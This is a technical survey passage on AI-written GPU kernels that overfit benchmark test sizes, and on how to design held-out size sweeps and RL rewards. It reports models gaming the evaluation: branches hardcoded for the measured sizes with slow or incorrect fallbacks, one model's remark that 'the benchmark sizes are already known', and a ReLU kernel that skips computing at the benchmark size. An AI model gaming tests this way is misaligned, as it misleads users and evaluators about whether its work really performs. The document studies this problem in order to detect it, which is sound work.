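Redko and colleagues also found that size had little effect when models wrote a new kernel for each size. They generated 20 kernels at each size on a grid, for three operations, and each kernel only had to work at the size requested. The share that worked stayed almost the same across the grid. Together with Du and colleagues' results, this suggests that unusual sizes aren't much harder for a model that knows about them in advance. The failures in AgentKernelArena arise when a kernel written for one set of sizes runs at another.

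### A model trained on KernelBench

Lange and colleagues also tested Kevin, a model that Baronio and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on single-size KernelBench tasks. For each robust-kbench task, they took the best of 40 kernels from each model. They list speedups for Kevin on 9 of the 12 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 10, and Qwen3-32B, an open model of Kevin's size, on 4. A missing speedup presumably means that no kernel passed.

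Kevin could evidently still write some kernels that work at more than one size after its training, since robust-kbench checks correctness in several configurations. But a best-of-40 result doesn't show how many of the other 39 attempts failed, or whether size was the reason. It also doesn't compare one model before and after training, because Kevin wasn't trained from Qwen3-32B.

AgentKernelArena could provide such a comparison. Its documentation, AMD's *What is AgentKernelArena?*, suggests using the arena to generate rewards for reinforcement learning, and now lists testing at held-out sizes as a standard feature. The default score gives 20 points for compiling, 100 for correctness and 100 times the speedup, all at the measured sizes. A developer could train a model on that score and use the held-out sizes only to test the model before and after training.

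## Does measuring several known sizes prevent it?

Testing a kernel at several sizes prevents the simplest kind of hardcoding, such as a loop that always ends at 4096. But a kernel can still have a fast branch for each measured size and slow or faulty code for all other sizes. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found such branches in kernels that frozen models had revised in a search loop. Of 53 kernels that had become faster in the measured configurations, 16 (30%) were wrong or little or no faster in a held-out configuration.

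### How the loop scored kernels

The models wrote their kernels in Metal, Apple's counterpart to CUDA, and all the kernels ran on an M1 Pro chip. Ten of the tasks are scientific computations, such as simulating a fluid on a grid, and come from an earlier paper, *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026). The other twelve, called Metal-ZK, are cryptographic. Each task has three measured configurations and one held-out configuration. In Metal-Sci, a task's configurations differ only in size. In Metal-ZK, eleven of the twelve held-out configurations change something other than size, such as the prime number used in the arithmetic. The declared domain is broader in both benchmarks than in KernelBench, because a kernel receives its sizes at run time and the instructions require general code.

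Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. Each run began with a working kernel. In every round the model wrote one revised version, and the test program compiled it, ran it in the three measured configurations and reported its errors and speeds. The revision replaced the current best kernel only if it had a higher score:

$$S = \begin{cases} (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3} & \text{if the kernel is correct in all three configurations} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

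Here $f_i$ is the share of the hardware's maximum speed that the kernel reaches in configuration $i$. Because the score is a geometric mean, a given percentage gain in speed has the same effect on it in any configuration. Doubling a kernel's speed at one size while leaving it unchanged at the other two raises the score by 26%.

After the last round, Gallego tested the best kernel in the held-out configuration, whose results the model never saw. Speedups here are relative to the starting kernel, not to PyTorch. A kernel counts as a win if its speedup in the measured configurations is at least 1.05. The win transfers if the kernel is also correct in the held-out configuration and at least 1.05 times as fast there. The 65 completed runs produced 53 wins, and Gallego sorted the 16 that did not transfer by cause:

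| Grade | Cause | Failures | Failures where only the size changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code tuned for the measured cases, with neglected code for others | 9 | 3 |
| B | Wrong results from code that no measured case tests | 2 | 1 |
| D | A strategy that suits only the measured cases | 3 | 2 |
| Benign | No room for improvement in the held-out case | 2 | 2 |

Grade C is for kernels with a branch written for a held-out configuration that the task description had disclosed. Four kernels had such a branch, and all four passed the held-out test, so they count among the 37 successes.

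For 22 of the 53 wins, the held-out configuration changed only the size. Eight of those 22 failed, or six excluding the two benign cases.

### Fast branches and slow fallbacks

The largest slowdown came from GPT-5.5's kernel for a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a cube of numbers down into waves. The measured cubes had sides of 32, 64 and 128. In outline, the kernel chose its code like this:

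```cpp
if (N == 32)       fft_32(/* ... */);
else if (N == 64)  fft_64(/* ... */);
else if (N == 128) fft_128(/* ... */);
else               direct_transform(/* ... */);   // N multiplications per output
```

The three specialised routines made the kernel 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel at the measured sizes. The held-out cube had a side of 256, so it went to the last line of code, which uses the direct method. That method performs 256 multiplications for every output, while a fast Fourier transform handles a row of 256 numbers in 8 stages, because $2^8 = 256$. Gallego estimates that the direct method does about 32 times as much arithmetic. On the held-out cube, the kernel ran at only 0.23 times the starting kernel's speed.

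This kernel still gave the correct answer at 256, so it is valid for its declared domain. The problem is that GPT-5.5 replaced a good general algorithm with a poor one. It could have kept the starting kernel's code for other sizes, but doing so would not have raised the score, since none of the measured sizes used that code.

GPT-5.5 also hardcoded grid widths in two simulations on square grids. Its kernel for the Ising model, a simplified magnet, has branches for widths of 256, 1024 and 2048. It was 1.09 times as fast as the starting kernel at those sizes and 0.88 times as fast at the held-out width of 1536. Its fluid simulation has a shortcut for a width of 256, and its speedup fell from 1.33 to 1.01 at the held-out width of 192. The model explained its early return for 256 by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

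Code can favour the measured cases without any such branch. In one cryptographic task, Opus rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table in each thread's registers. The measured configurations used the routine three times per thread, and on them the new kernel was 2.1 times as fast as the starting kernel. The held-out configuration used it fifteen times per thread, which overfilled the registers and cut the speed to 0.34 times the starting kernel's.

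Apart from these two, the grade A kernels ran at between 0.88 and 1.01 times the starting kernel's speed in the held-out configuration, so users of those seven would lose the promised speedup but little else. All nine gave correct results.

### A branch that returns wrong numbers

Opus's kernel for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution, gave wrong results at the held-out size. Each sample is a vector of length d, and the measured lengths were 8, 16 and 32. For five rounds Opus reached only 2% to 4% of the chip's peak speed. In the sixth, it made the length a compile-time constant:

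```cpp
if (d == 8)       run<8>(/* ... */);
else if (d == 16) run<16>(/* ... */);
else              run<32>(/* ... */);   // d = 24 also comes here
```

With the loops fully unrolled, the speed at d = 8 rose from 121 to 970 billion operations per second. The final kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the original across the measured sizes.

At the held-out length of 24, the last line treats the data as if it had length 32. The code reads row i of a matrix from position 32i instead of 24i, and each row sum includes eight extra numbers. The kernel raised no error, but the covariance of the samples, which describes how their components vary together, was about ten standard deviations from the correct value. This is the same flaw as in the convolution kernel from robust-kbench whose "fallback" handled only filters of width 5.

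The other two models got a similar speedup without the fault. Gemini's kernel was 10.7 times as fast at the measured sizes and 17.6 times as fast at the held-out length, 24, because it had general code for other lengths. GPT-5.5 wrote branches for 8, 16, 24 and 32, plus a general fallback. Its kernel was 7.2 times as fast at the measured sizes and 18.6 times as fast at 24. Because GPT-5.5 had guessed the held-out length, the test ran the branch for 24 and left the fallback untested.

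Gemini wrote the other grade B kernel, for a cryptographic task whose held-out case used a different prime number. The kernel had code for that prime, but one constant was slightly wrong. The measured cases never ran this code, so the feedback could not reveal the mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote the corresponding constant correctly, and its kernel ran 27 times as fast as the original in the held-out case.

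### Strategies that fit the measured sizes

Opus's own Ising kernel has no branch on size. It copies a five-entry table into fast shared memory and makes the threads wait until the copy is complete. This helped on the smallest grid but made the kernel slightly slower on both larger ones, at 0.96 times the original speed. The overall speedup was still 1.13, which implies a speedup of nearly 1.6 on the smallest grid, since

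$$(1.57 \times 0.96 \times 0.96)^{1/3} \approx 1.13$$

The loop therefore kept a kernel that had become slower at two of its three measured sizes. At the held-out width, it ran at 0.94 times the original speed. More measured sizes would help here only if the score also penalised slowdowns at individual sizes.

Opus's fluid simulation is the other grade D case that involves size. It limits each block to 64 threads, and its speedup fell from 1.46 to 0.97. A cryptographic kernel by Gemini similarly relied on evenly distributed inputs and lost nearly all of its 6.9-fold speedup when a few values became very common.

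The two benign failures involve no such mismatch. Opus made a simulation of sound waves 1.26 times as fast, with most of the gain on the smallest measured grid, where arithmetic was the bottleneck. On the held-out grid, the original and revised kernels both ran at about 97% of the limit set by memory bandwidth, so even a perfect kernel would have been only about 3% faster and missed the 1.05 threshold. A cryptographic transform by Gemini hit the same kind of limit at a larger size. Neither kernel sacrifices speed or correctness for its benchmark gain, so counting them as cheating would punish real improvements.

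### When the task description names the held-out case

Three of the Metal-ZK descriptions mistakenly included the held-out configuration. One gave the modulus, the number the arithmetic divides by to get remainders, as "3329 or 8380417", although the measured cases used only 3329. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each modulus.

Gallego then ran all three models on these three tasks again, once with the original description and once with the held-out details removed. With the details present, four of the nine final kernels had a branch for the held-out case. All four branches disappeared with the shortened descriptions. However, removing a value does little if a model can guess it from common practice. GPT-5.5 wrote one new branch for a held-out case that its description no longer mentioned, a 32-byte width that is standard in a published signature scheme. It also tuned the other widths,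 and the kernel's speedup transferred.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about speed. Without their special branch, three of the four kernels were still at least ten times as fast as the original in the held-out case. The fourth, GPT-5.5's kernel for the modulus task, fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68, which Gallego attributes to the missing branch. But the other two models did better on that task without the disclosure. Opus went from a wrong answer to 2.29 times the original speed, and Gemini went from 0.54 to 2.17. With one run per condition, chance could explain any of these changes. Seven of the nine kernels passed the held-out test with the disclosure, and eight passed without it.

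Counting the four original grade C kernels as failures would raise the failure rate from 30% to 38%. The higher figure is probably too high, because some of them would have passed without the disclosure.

The same problem arises when a benchmark publishes its tensor sizes, as Atrex-Bench does. An agent can write a branch for each size, and a test at those sizes would not show how the kernel performs at others.

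### How feedback inflates a score

Gallego also proves a limit on how far a kernel's measured score can be from its true average. The theory assumes N test cases drawn at random from a larger set, and a search that receives k bits of feedback. Each bit answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a new kernel beat the old one. With k answers, the search can reach at most $2^{k+1}$ different kernels. The more kernels it can reach, the more likely one of them is to score well on the test cases by luck.

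With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the final kernel's measured score exceeds its true average by no more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Apart from small terms, r grows with $\sqrt{k/N}$. Four times as much feedback doubles the possible error, and four times as many test cases halve it.

With three test cases and ten rounds of one-bit feedback, r is 1.33B at 95% confidence, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole range of scores. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 test cases. The real loop returned detailed speeds, which Gallego counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds, so the same reduction would take about 67,000 cases.

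A second theorem shows that a search can inflate its score at this rate. Suppose 48 test cases fall into 12 groups that are equally common in the larger set, and a kernel can detect which group it is running on. By chance, some groups will be more common than others among the 48. The search pairs the groups and uses one comparison per pair to find which is more common in the test. It then writes a kernel that is faster on the more common group in each pair and slower by the same amount on the other. The kernel's average over the larger set stays the same, but its measured score rises. With the largest speed differences the theorem allows, six comparisons add an average of at least 3 points on a 100-point scale. In simulations they added about 14.

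Gallego checked these proofs by computer, taking two standard inequalities as given. The proofs show that a suitable strategy exists, but not that a language model will find it, so the claim that they make such gaming inevitable goes too far. In fact, 37 of the 53 wins did transfer. The theory also assumes that test cases are drawn at random, whereas these benchmarks have three fixed ones that a kernel can list. It cannot predict the 30% failure rate, or what a kernel will do at a size outside the set the test cases were drawn from.

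The theory is more useful for choosing test sizes. If a kernel names L sizes, and no size has a probability above p, naming them inflates the expected score by at most

$$2\sigma L\sqrt{p/N}$$

where σ is the most that a branch can change the score. With 100,000 possible sizes of about equal probability, a few branches therefore gain almost nothing. This protection covers only branches that name individual sizes. A condition such as `n < 1024` covers many sizes at once. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, a search that grouped them into ranges inflated its score over 40 times as much as one that named them individually.

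### How much the 30% can support

The failure rate comes from one chip and, with few exceptions, one run per model and task. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 20% to 44%. But wins on the same task share a starting kernel and a held-out case, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The models were frozen, so the rate applies to search loops, not to reinforcement learning.

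Timing noise affects several of the cases that involve size. On a heat simulation in Metal-Sci, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 found an improvement, so both runs ended with the starting kernel. Yet in the held-out measurements, these unchanged kernels ran at 0.86 and 0.82 times their own speed. In *Metal-Sci*, Gallego warns that results at a single size can shift considerably between sessions, partly because of the chip's temperature.

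The two Ising results, 0.88 and 0.94, could therefore be noise. The two fluid simulations lost more of their speedup than this much noise would easily explain, but their results, 1.01 and 0.97, are too close to the threshold to classify with confidence. The Fourier transform and the Monte Carlo kernel are clear failures. The cryptographic timings seem steadier. Repeated measurements of three starting kernels varied by less than 1%, although those of a fourth varied by about 10%.

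The grades are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 assigned them from the complete record of each run and had to cite specific code or measurements for each grade. A second model graded 21 kernels without seeing the first grades and agreed on 15. It graded Opus's Ising kernel and fluid simulation as benign, which would leave only four failures due to size.

Gallego repeated three of Opus's cryptographic runs. One kernel again transferred fully. In the second run, Opus wrote different code with almost the same slowdown in the held-out case (0.890 times the original speed, compared with 0.894). In the third, where the registers had overfilled the first time, Opus found no improvement. Whether a particular shortcut appears therefore depends partly on chance.

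Kernels that pass the 1.05 threshold also differ widely in how much of their speedup they keep at the held-out size. Opus's kernel for the cryptographic task with unevenly distributed inputs dropped from a speedup of 8.36 to 1.18 but still counts as a success. All three models' kernels for a plasma simulation kept nearly all of their speedup, with held-out speedups between 1.9 and 2.9.

The winning kernels gave wrong answers much less often than they lost speed. Of the 53, 51 were correct at the held-out configurations, a rate similar to that for edited kernels in AgentKernelArena, where agents also saw several sizes.

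### Larger sets of known sizes

A kernel tuned on a few sizes can stay fast over a much wider range. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve an attention kernel for seven days. They scored the kernel on eight configurations, with sequence lengths from 4,096 to 32,768. They later timed it in 80 configurations, 72 of them new, with lengths from 1,024 to 131,072. It was faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library in 68 of the 80 and faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source kernel, in 74. On average, it was about 10% faster than cuDNN and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4. But every sequence length and batch size was a power of two, so the test would miss many faults in how the kernel handles elements left over after it divides the input into blocks.

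Measuring more known cases does not guarantee that a kernel will be fast on others. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that had spent two days on an attention kernel for a grid of 40 test scenarios. On another evaluator's 26 configurations, the kernel initially ran at 0.009 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 because it sent some of them to a slow fallback. These differed in attention type as well as size. The agent then worked with access to the new configurations and reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 68 hours, including a long idle period. This result does not show how the kernel would perform on further configurations.

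### Gallego's six design rules

Gallego turns the failures into advice for anyone who builds a held-out test:

1. Check that the task description does not reveal the held-out case.
2. Hold out something that a model cannot guess from a short list, and avoid natural values such as powers of two when choosing sizes.
3. Do not rely on instructions that forbid gaming.
4. Search the code for branches on the configuration, but also run the kernel in cases it cannot anticipate.
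5. Measure speed as well as correctness in the held-out case.
6. Report why kernels failed along with how many failed.

The study most strongly supports measuring speed, because a held-out test of correctness alone would have caught only 2 of the 16 failures. It also directly supports avoiding powers of two, since GPT-5.5's grid kernels had no branches for widths of 192 and 1536. But avoiding them is no guarantee, because GPT-5.5 did write a branch for 24, which is not a power of two either.

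The evidence against relying on instructions is weaker. One task description prohibited hardcoding configuration values as compile-time constants. Opus complied by reading the value at run time, but its kernel then branched on whether the value was 2, the only one in the measured cases. None of the instructions prohibited such branches or asked for equal speed in all configurations. The study therefore shows that a narrow prohibition can fail, but it did not test whether a clear request for general performance would work.

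## How should a test at unseen sizes be built?

A good test at unseen sizes combines sizes chosen to trigger common faults with others drawn at random from the declared domain. Random sizes alone are weak, because eight of them have about a two in three chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of the domain. The test also has to measure speed, because most of the failures Gallego found were kernels that gave correct answers but ran slowly.

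### Declare the domain first

The first step is to list the sizes the kernel must support, before anyone sees the kernel. For example, the KernelBench task for which GPT-5.5 wrote its 64-channel loop normalises the channels in 16 equal groups, so the number of channels must be a multiple of 16. The reference would fail with 50 channels, so a test at that size would provide no information about the kernel.

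Suppose a kernel's loop always stops at 64 channels, or earlier if there are fewer, and the declared domain allows multiples of 16 up to 256. Tests at 16, 32, 48 and 64 channels all pass, and the smallest size that exposes the fault is 80. Of the 16 valid channel counts, 12 are above 64, so one uniform random draw finds the fault 75% of the time. If the declared domain stops at 64, the kernel is correct and should pass.

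Dimensions also depend on each other. A can be multiplied by B only if A has as many columns as B has rows. A generator should draw M, K and N once each, then build A as M × K and B as K × N. If it drew the two inner dimensions separately from 1,000 possible values, only one pair in 1,000 would match. *TENSURE* reports a similar problem in tests of sparse tensor compilers, where generic generators wasted about 96% of their budget on malformed inputs.

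In KernelBench's format, some of these links are between the inputs and the constructor arguments. A linear layer built for rows of 128 numbers can't process rows of 256, so a sweep that varies the row length has to change both `get_inputs()` and `get_init_inputs()`.

### Choose sizes for the faults they reveal

Suppose a softmax kernel must support 1 to 65,536 rows and 1 to 16,384 columns, and the benchmark measures it at 4096 × 4096. A sweep might include these sizes:

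| Kind of size | Examples (rows × columns) | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 × 1, 5 × 3 | Wrong padding values, grids that round down to zero blocks |
| Next to a power of two | 64 × 1023, 64 × 1025 | Missing tail masks, one thread per element in a single block |
| Prime | 131 × 4003 | Loads of four numbers, other assumptions about divisibility |
| Much smaller | 16 × 100 | Loops that always run to 4,096 |
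| Much larger | 64 × 16384 | Fixed buffers, loops that stop early |
| Lopsided | 65536 × 2, 1 × 16381 | Swapped rows and columns, grids that cover only one dimension properly |

One exploit in Zhang and colleagues' audit shows why tests should include small and lopsided sizes. KernelBench's hinge loss task has a square matrix of predictions, with 32,768 rows and columns, and a list of targets that are each 1 or −1. The reference multiplies each column by its own target, subtracts the products from 1, replaces negative results with zero and takes the mean. Kimi K2.6's kernel multiplied each row by a target instead, and still passed all four hidden tests, which changed the values but not the size.

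With KernelBench's random predictions between 0 and 1, the two means typically differ by about 0.4/N for an N × N matrix. At N = 32,768 that is roughly 0.00001, far below the tolerance of 0.001. At N = 8 it is about 0.05, which the same check would nearly always catch. A matrix with more rows than columns would also expose the mistake, because the kernel would read past the end of the list of targets.

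Very large sizes can reveal faults unrelated to the tensor's row length. KernelBench's ReLU input, at 4096 × 393216, has about 1.61 billion elements. A signed 32-bit integer holds values up to about 2.15 billion, so a kernel that uses one to index the elements works at this size. Doubling the number of rows gives 3.22 billion elements, and the index overflows. The input alone then needs about 13 gigabytes, so this test makes sense only if the declared domain includes sizes that large.

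### How many random sizes are enough?

Hand-picked sizes catch the faults that somebody anticipated. Random sizes can catch others, but only if there are enough of them. If a kernel fails on a share $p$ of the domain, the chance that $m$ independent draws all miss the fault is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^m$$

| Share of the domain that fails | Chance that 8 draws miss it | Draws needed for 95% detection |
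|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |

A kernel that passes at eight random sizes may still fail at a large share of the sizes in the domain. At 95% confidence, eight passes rule out only failure rates above about 31%.

How test sizes are drawn matters as much as how many are drawn. A kernel that assumes multiples of 16 fails at 15 of every 16 uniformly drawn sizes, so two draws would both miss the fault only 0.4% of the time. A sampler that picks only powers of two from 16 up will never find it. In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write matrix multiplication kernels for 1,000 combinations of M, N and K. Each dimension takes one of ten values from 64 to 16,384, all multiples of 64, so a kernel that assumes multiples of 16 would be correct at all 1,000 combinations.

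Uniform draws rarely produce small sizes. Only one number in 16 between 1 and 16,384 is 1,024 or less, so eight uniform draws are all above 1,024 60% of the time. A test can instead draw an exponent uniformly between 0 and 14, raise 2 to that power and round to a whole number, which gives 1,024 or less about 71% of the time. A sweep can draw half of its random sizes with each method.

No practical number of random draws will reliably find a fault that occurs at only one length. If a kernel has a bad branch for a single length out of 16,384, 59 uniform draws have about a 0.4% chance of hitting it. Reading the code is far more effective. A script can collect the constants in the kernel and add each one and its neighbours to the sweep, such as 63, 64 and 65 for a kernel that contains 64.

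### Check the answers and the speed

Rounding errors usually grow with the number of terms in a sum, so a tolerance chosen at one size may be wrong at another. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adding a million 32-bit numbers in a different order can change the result by about 0.00012, and that several such steps in a row can raise the error to about 0.0006, so they set the tolerance at 0.001. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. A sweep with much longer rows than the original could reject correct kernels for the same reason.

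Computing the reference in 64-bit precision helps because nearly all the error then comes from the kernel. The tolerance can be set from the error of a kernel known to be correct at the same size.

Su and colleagues check matrix multiplication without a tolerance. They fill both matrices with zeros and ones, so every result is a whole number. The 16-bit format represents whole numbers up to 2,048 exactly, and they require an exact match for every result below that. If half the entries are ones and a kernel skips the last of the 1,001 products in each sum, about a quarter of the results will be too low by exactly 1, because the skipped product is 1 in a quarter of cases. For longer sums, they can lower the share of ones to keep the results small. The method also works for plain sums, but not for softmax, whose results are fractions.

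Leftover data in memory can hide a fault, as in the row sum that is correct whenever the memory after the row contains zeros. Filling the output and any spare memory with an invalid number before each run exposes such faults. The sweep should also call the same kernel at several sizes in one process, to catch code that stores the size of its first input and reuses it. After a crash, the test has to start a new process, because the error may affect every later call in the old one.

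The test should time the baseline at every size where it times the kernel, since even general code slows down at awkward sizes. Su and colleagues run the kernel and the baseline in random order, for at least 30 seconds after a 10-second warm-up. Timing the baseline against a copy of itself shows how large a difference noise can produce.

Very small sizes are useful for testing correctness but not speed. Tehrani and colleagues dropped training problems whose reference ran for less than a millisecond, because noise and launch time dominate such measurements. A sweep can apply the same limit to its speed measurements at each size.

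### A size generator tested on planted faults

In *The Correctness Illusion*, Sarkar tested a generator that follows much of this procedure. Each operation has a schema that names its dimensions and lists which tensors use them. The generator picks one value for each dimension from a list that mixes boundary and ordinary sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. It then builds all the inputs from those values. A 64-bit reference on the CPU provides the correct answer. Every case comes from a stored random seed, so anyone can replay a failure exactly.

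Sarkar ran the generator on 15 correct kernels and nine with a planted fault. It caught every faulty kernel and passed every correct one. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty attention kernel and repeated the test on five GPU models. The pass-or-fail results were the same on each.

Only three of the nine faults depend on size, two in softmax kernels and one in a matrix multiplication. The softmax kernel that fills its padding with zeros failed 13 of 30 cases. Eight draws would miss it only about 1% of the time, because so many sizes on the list trigger it.

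The other six faults provide little evidence about testing at new sizes. One kernel computes GELU, an activation function, but leaves out a factor of one half, so its output is twice the correct value. Sarkar lists it among the kernels that a fixed-size check accepts. But an error that large exceeds KernelBench's tolerances for ordinary inputs, so KernelBench's own check should reject the kernel at the original sizes.

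Planting faults shows how well a test detects them, but not how common such faults are. A test that catches nine out of nine planted faults could still miss a fault in a real kernel.

The companion study of test inputs compares mixtures of sizes on ten faulty kernels. Ordinary sizes caught the fault in 64% of runs, the standard mixture in 71% and boundary sizes in 78%, all without rejecting a correct kernel. Extreme input values caught it in 99% of runs, but that test also rejected correct kernels in 94% of runs. Sarkar traces the false alarms to a rule that failed any output containing an invalid number, even when the reference returned one too. Anyone who builds a sweep should therefore run some known-correct kernels through it before trusting the failures it reports.

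### AMD's workflow and its cost

Developers can add a test at unseen sizes to an existing benchmark without changing its main score. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) describes the tool that AgentKernelArena provides for this. Someone has to start it by hand after the agent has finished, separately from the normal benchmark run.

The first command asks a coding agent to write new sizes for each task, with a ten-minute limit in AMD's example. The tool saves them in a folder that the version-control system ignores, so nobody publishes them by accident. The second command puts these sizes into the tests of the original and optimised kernels. For Triton tasks it replaces the list of test sizes, and for HIP tasks it changes `get_inputs()`.

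Running the original as well doubles the work. With eight sizes for each of 196 tasks, one complete evaluation involves 3,136 combinations of kernel and size, and all the runs by Younesian and colleagues together involve about 75,000. Writing the sizes would take about 33 hours if every task used its full ten minutes, but the same sizes can be used for every agent.

Keeping the sizes secret also stops outsiders from checking the published failure rates exactly. They can run AMD's script, but it will probably give them different sizes. The agent that writes the sizes reads the original kernel rather than the optimised one, so it can't target a constant that the optimising agent added later, such as a limit of 32 rows. A second set of sizes, written after reading the finished kernel, would find more of these limits, but it would make comparisons between agents less fair because each agent would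 face different sizes.

### Removing the sizes from the prompt

Another approach is to withhold the measured size from the model in the first place. Zhang and colleagues did this for the four KernelBench tasks on which they had confirmed exploits, including the hinge loss. They removed the functions that create the inputs, along with every batch size and dimension. In their place, they added comments that name the dimensions without giving numbers:

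```python
# x: (batch_size, sequence_length, input_size)
```

The evaluation still used the original sizes, and none of the new kernels contained the earlier exploit. But Zhang and colleagues don't report generating new kernels from the old prompt for comparison, so some of the exploits might have disappeared by chance. They also left out the two kernels with loop bounds of 64 and 128, which they consider legitimate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether hiding the sizes reduces hardcoded dimensions.

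Leaving the sizes out of the prompt should at least prevent a model from copying 131072 into its kernel. The model may still remember the sizes, because KernelBench is public, and it can still assume that rows are a multiple of four. In a search loop, error messages may also reveal the sizes.

Zhang and colleagues changed only four tasks because someone has to write the comments by hand, and some tasks have complicated inputs. They also expect kernels without constant loop bounds to run slower. A model can avoid part of this slowdown by writing code that compiles a separate version for each input size, as Kevin did with the width of its convolution window, but the first call at each new size then takes longer.

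FlashInfer-Bench's labels offer a compromise because they keep the most useful constants but initially withhold the numbers a kernel should read at run time.

### Putting a sweep into the reward

A test after training can measure the problem, but it doesn't discourage the model from hardcoding sizes. For that, the sizes have to affect the reward. One possible reward uses the original size $n_0$ and $m$ new sizes, drawn afresh for every kernel after the model has submitted it:

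$$R(k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is wrong at any of } n_0, n_1, \ldots, n_m \\ f(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ combines the speedups at all the sizes, and $f$ grows with $s$. The sizes should be drawn anew for each kernel because a model could learn a fixed list and write a branch for each entry. New draws also make it safer to report which size failed, since the next kernel will be tested at different sizes. A separate set of sizes should be kept out of training for the final test.

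How many draws does training need? Return to the group of four kernels in which two general ones score 1.3 and two faster ones score 1.4 if they pass. Suppose the faster ones now have a fault that affects 5% of sizes, and each kernel faces eight fresh sizes. A faulty kernel passes 66% of the time, so its average score is about 0.93, well below 1.3. GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation within each group, which changes the result:

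| Result for the two faulty kernels | Probability | Their average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 44% | +1 |
| One passes | 45% | −0.52 |
| Neither passes | 11% | −1 |

The overall average is about +0.10, so training would still slightly favour the faulty kernels. When both pass, the division makes a 10% gain in speed count as much as a complete failure does when neither passes. With ten sizes per kernel, the average turns negative. If all four kernels are tested at the same random sizes and the faulty ones fail at the same ones, it takes 14 sizes. An algorithm that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide, like Dr. Kernel's, would need only two. Adding boundary and prime sizes to the random ones would reduce the number of sizes needed for most common faults.

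Requiring a kernel to pass at every size also makes rewards rarer, which can stall a weak model's training. Tehrani and colleagues found that the reward soon stopped rising for smaller Qwen models, apparently because these models could solve only a limited number of problems. A developer can give partial credit for the share of sizes at which a kernel passes, but reward speed only if it passes at all of them.

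The way of combining speedups matters too. Consider a general kernel and one tuned for the first of four sizes:

| Kernel | Speedups at four sizes | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| Tuned for one size | 4.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.13 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic mean, which AgentKernelArena uses in its score, favours the tuned kernel, while the geometric mean and the worst case favour the general one. But a worst-case reward depends on a single noisy measurement, and if one size can't be made faster, it gives no credit for improvement at the others. A geometric mean with a penalty for any clear slowdown largely avoids both problems.

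### The extra computing time

Most CUDA kernels need to be compiled only once per sweep, so how long a sweep takes depends mainly on the time spent testing each size. If compiling takes 30 seconds and testing one size takes 2, testing nine sizes instead of one raises the total from 32 seconds to 48. Testing nine sizes would take at least six minutes with Su and colleagues' timing method, which needs at least 40 seconds per size, and four and a half hours with CUDA-L1's half-hour measurements.

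Most of this compute goes to timing, so a trainer can check correctness at many sizes and measure speed at only two or three. The trainer can also test the smallest sizes first and stop at the first failure. Halving all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth, so small correctness tests take very little compute.

Changing the test sizes makes it harder to reuse old results. Tehrani and colleagues stored each kernel's score and looked it up when the model wrote the same code again. Over three weeks, these lookups covered about 16% of evaluations and saved 227.6 hours. If sizes are drawn at random for each test, a stored failure remains valid, but a kernel that passed once might fail at the next set of sizes. A trainer would have to test it again or give up the extra chance of finding a fault.

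### Systems that come close

Several systems have some of these features, but none specifies fresh sizes for each kernel during reinforcement learning. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a system that trains models to write kernels for Moore Threads GPUs. Its reward uses the share of randomized tests that a kernel passes, and counts speed only for kernels that pass the correctness check. The reward definition doesn't specify whether tensor sizes vary across the tests.

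The same uncertainty applies to Mahmud and colleagues' system, which runs at least five test cases per kernel. Their reward also stops rising once a kernel is 16 times as fast as a sequential CPU program, so hardcoding a dimension to go faster than that earns no more reward.

Su and colleagues train on many sizes, but all from their fixed grid. Their reward averages speedups over repeated runs, then subtracts penalties for numerical error and code length. The length penalty discourages a long list of branches for particular sizes, but it also discourages a guard and a general fallback.

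AgentKernelArena could supply the tests for such training, but it includes no trainer, according to AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes*.

The clearest example of a split between measured and held-out sizes is Google DeepMind's work with AlphaEvolve, a search system that uses frozen models. AlphaEvolve improved the rule that chooses tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training. Engineers collected input sizes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve optimise the rule on half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked more generally. The new rule made the kernels 23% faster on average than the expert-written rule did, and Google put it into use.

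This split tests less than a full sweep would. The held-out sizes came from the same users as the measured ones, so they show how well the rule handles typical work, but not unusual boundary cases. Omitting those cases is less risky here because AlphaEvolve could change only the choice of tiles, not the kernel's arithmetic. A poor choice would make the kernel slower but shouldn't make its answer wrong.

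## What do tests at many sizes still miss?

Tests at many sizes can miss faults that appear only with certain values, data types, memory layouts or thread timings. They can also miss a kernel that treats the benchmark's size as a special case. For example, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returns its input unchanged at 4096 × 393216 and computes ReLU at every other size.

### A shortcut that works only at the measured size

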